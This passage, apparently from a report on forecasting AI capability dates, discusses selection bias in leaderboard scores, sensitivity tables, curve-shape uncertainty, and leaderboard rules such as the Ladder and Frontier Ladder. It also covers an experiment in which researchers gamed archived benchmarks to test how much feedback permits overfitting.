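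The selection-aware estimate depends on a pool size and a publication rule that the analyst has partly guessed. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation over a stated range of guesses. Suppose the target is 5 points above the published frontier, scores rise by 14 points a year, and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point. The naive forecast is then 4.3 months. The next table gives the months until the best existing system, released or not, reaches the target.

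| Equally good public systems at the top | No delay before release | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

A negative number means some private system has already passed the target. If the analyst can't rule out a six-month delay, they don't know even the sign of the answer, and it is better to publish the table without a headline date. A forecast for released systems uses only the first column, where the answer stays between 5.0 and 6.4 months. Selection makes forecasts least reliable for events that seem close. For a target 28 points away, the whole table would run from 18.7 to 26.2 months, which is precise enough to be useful.

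Analysts should also leave the date out of the headline if its order of magnitude depends on their assumptions. In the earlier example of a benchmark with an unknown ceiling, changing the last score by four points moved the near-plateau from one month away to 30 months away. An analyst whose allowance for selection could plausibly be anywhere from zero to four points therefore can't report a meaningful date.

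Selection is only one source of disagreement, so the analysis should also vary the trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* split the history at April 2024 instead of by type of model and found a gain of about 15 points a year since then. Using 15 points a year instead of 14 brings the date for a target 28 points away forward by 49 days, almost as much as the growing inflation pushed it back.

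The shape of the curve can matter far more to a forecast date. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curves fit METR's results equally well. A linear trend gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when systems can handle tasks that take a person 125 years, while a quadratic trend gives July 2028 to March 2032.

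Testing each curve on data left out of the fit, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does, can help choose between shapes but is little help with the publication rule, because the left-out scores went through the same selection as the others.

### Leaderboard rules that would make selection known

Leaderboard operators could replace some of these guesses with facts, most simply by publishing next to each score how many variants the developer tested. That number gives the pool size for the likelihood, though the correction also depends on how similar the variants are. Developers may object to revealing how much they test, and the count would still miss variants they try only on their own machines.

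Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to be enough. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark documents only 10.7% of the items in their reporting scheme. They built the scheme around information that is already public, partly because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Variant counts are rarely public, so an operator would probably have to require them for listing.

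Keeping every dated snapshot takes less work and no cooperation from developers. The operator has to store the test version with each score and mark results it later finds to be wrong, or readers will keep citing them. An index that re-estimates old scores needs to keep whole editions, because its latest table no longer contains the numbers behind earlier forecasts.

A third approach restricts what the leaderboard reveals. Under the Ladder rule, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, the operator tests every submission on hidden questions but announces a new score only if it beats the current best by a set margin. If the best is 80% and the margin is 1 point, a submission that scores 80.6% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, while one that scores 81.3% becomes the new record. This keeps developers from using small random changes in their scores to tune later submissions to the test.

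For an analyst, the rule has the further advantage that the bar is public. If *R* is the old record, *m* the margin and *y* the new score, and *n* submissions failed before it, the likelihood for independent submissions is

L = F(*R* + *m* | θ)^*n* × f(*y* | θ).

Even if the operator does not publish *n*, the analyst can use the truncated likelihood with a bar of *R* + *m*. Luck may still inflate new records, but the analyst no longer has to guess the rule that produced them.

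The drawback is that real improvements smaller than the margin stay hidden. The published frontier can lag by up to *m* points, so the date error can reach *m*/*s* years. With a 1-point margin, that is 26 days if the frontier rises 14 points a year, but six months if it rises 2 points a year. Readers also don't see scores below first place. An operator could partly make up for this by releasing the full results when it retires the test.

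The Ladder compares models on a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) extends it to leaderboards that score several things at once, such as coding, law and translation, and let readers choose how to weight them. Suppose the table already has a model that is perfect at coding and useless at law, and a new model has the opposite strengths. The new model is no better for a reader who cares only about coding, but much better for one who cares only about law. The paper's rule, the Frontier Ladder, therefore keeps a new model if it beats the best so far by a margin under at least one allowed weighting. The rule also adds random noise to the comparisons and to the scores it releases, which limits what developers can learn about the hidden questions.

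This flexibility requires a larger test. If the number of criteria and the accuracy are fixed, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Adding criteria raises the number of questions exponentially, until it grows with the square root of the number of submissions instead. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how the requirements grow.

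Allouah and Duchi attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks to see how much detailed feedback could help someone game a leaderboard. They submitted thousands of systems, each of which used a random rule to choose which of two real models would answer each question. They then combined the rules that had received encouraging feedback into one final system. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed the task-by-task scores of any system that no earlier system had matched or beaten on every task.

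The final system came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task-by-task scores, but it never came first on the fresh questions. On one benchmark, HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-by-task scores.

These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They also found that larger margins eventually made the published scores less accurate, because the leaderboard withheld too many real improvements. An operator choosing a margin has to weigh the risk of false records against delays in reporting real ones. On a benchmark near its ceiling, where progress is slow, even a small margin can delay the report of a real advance by months.
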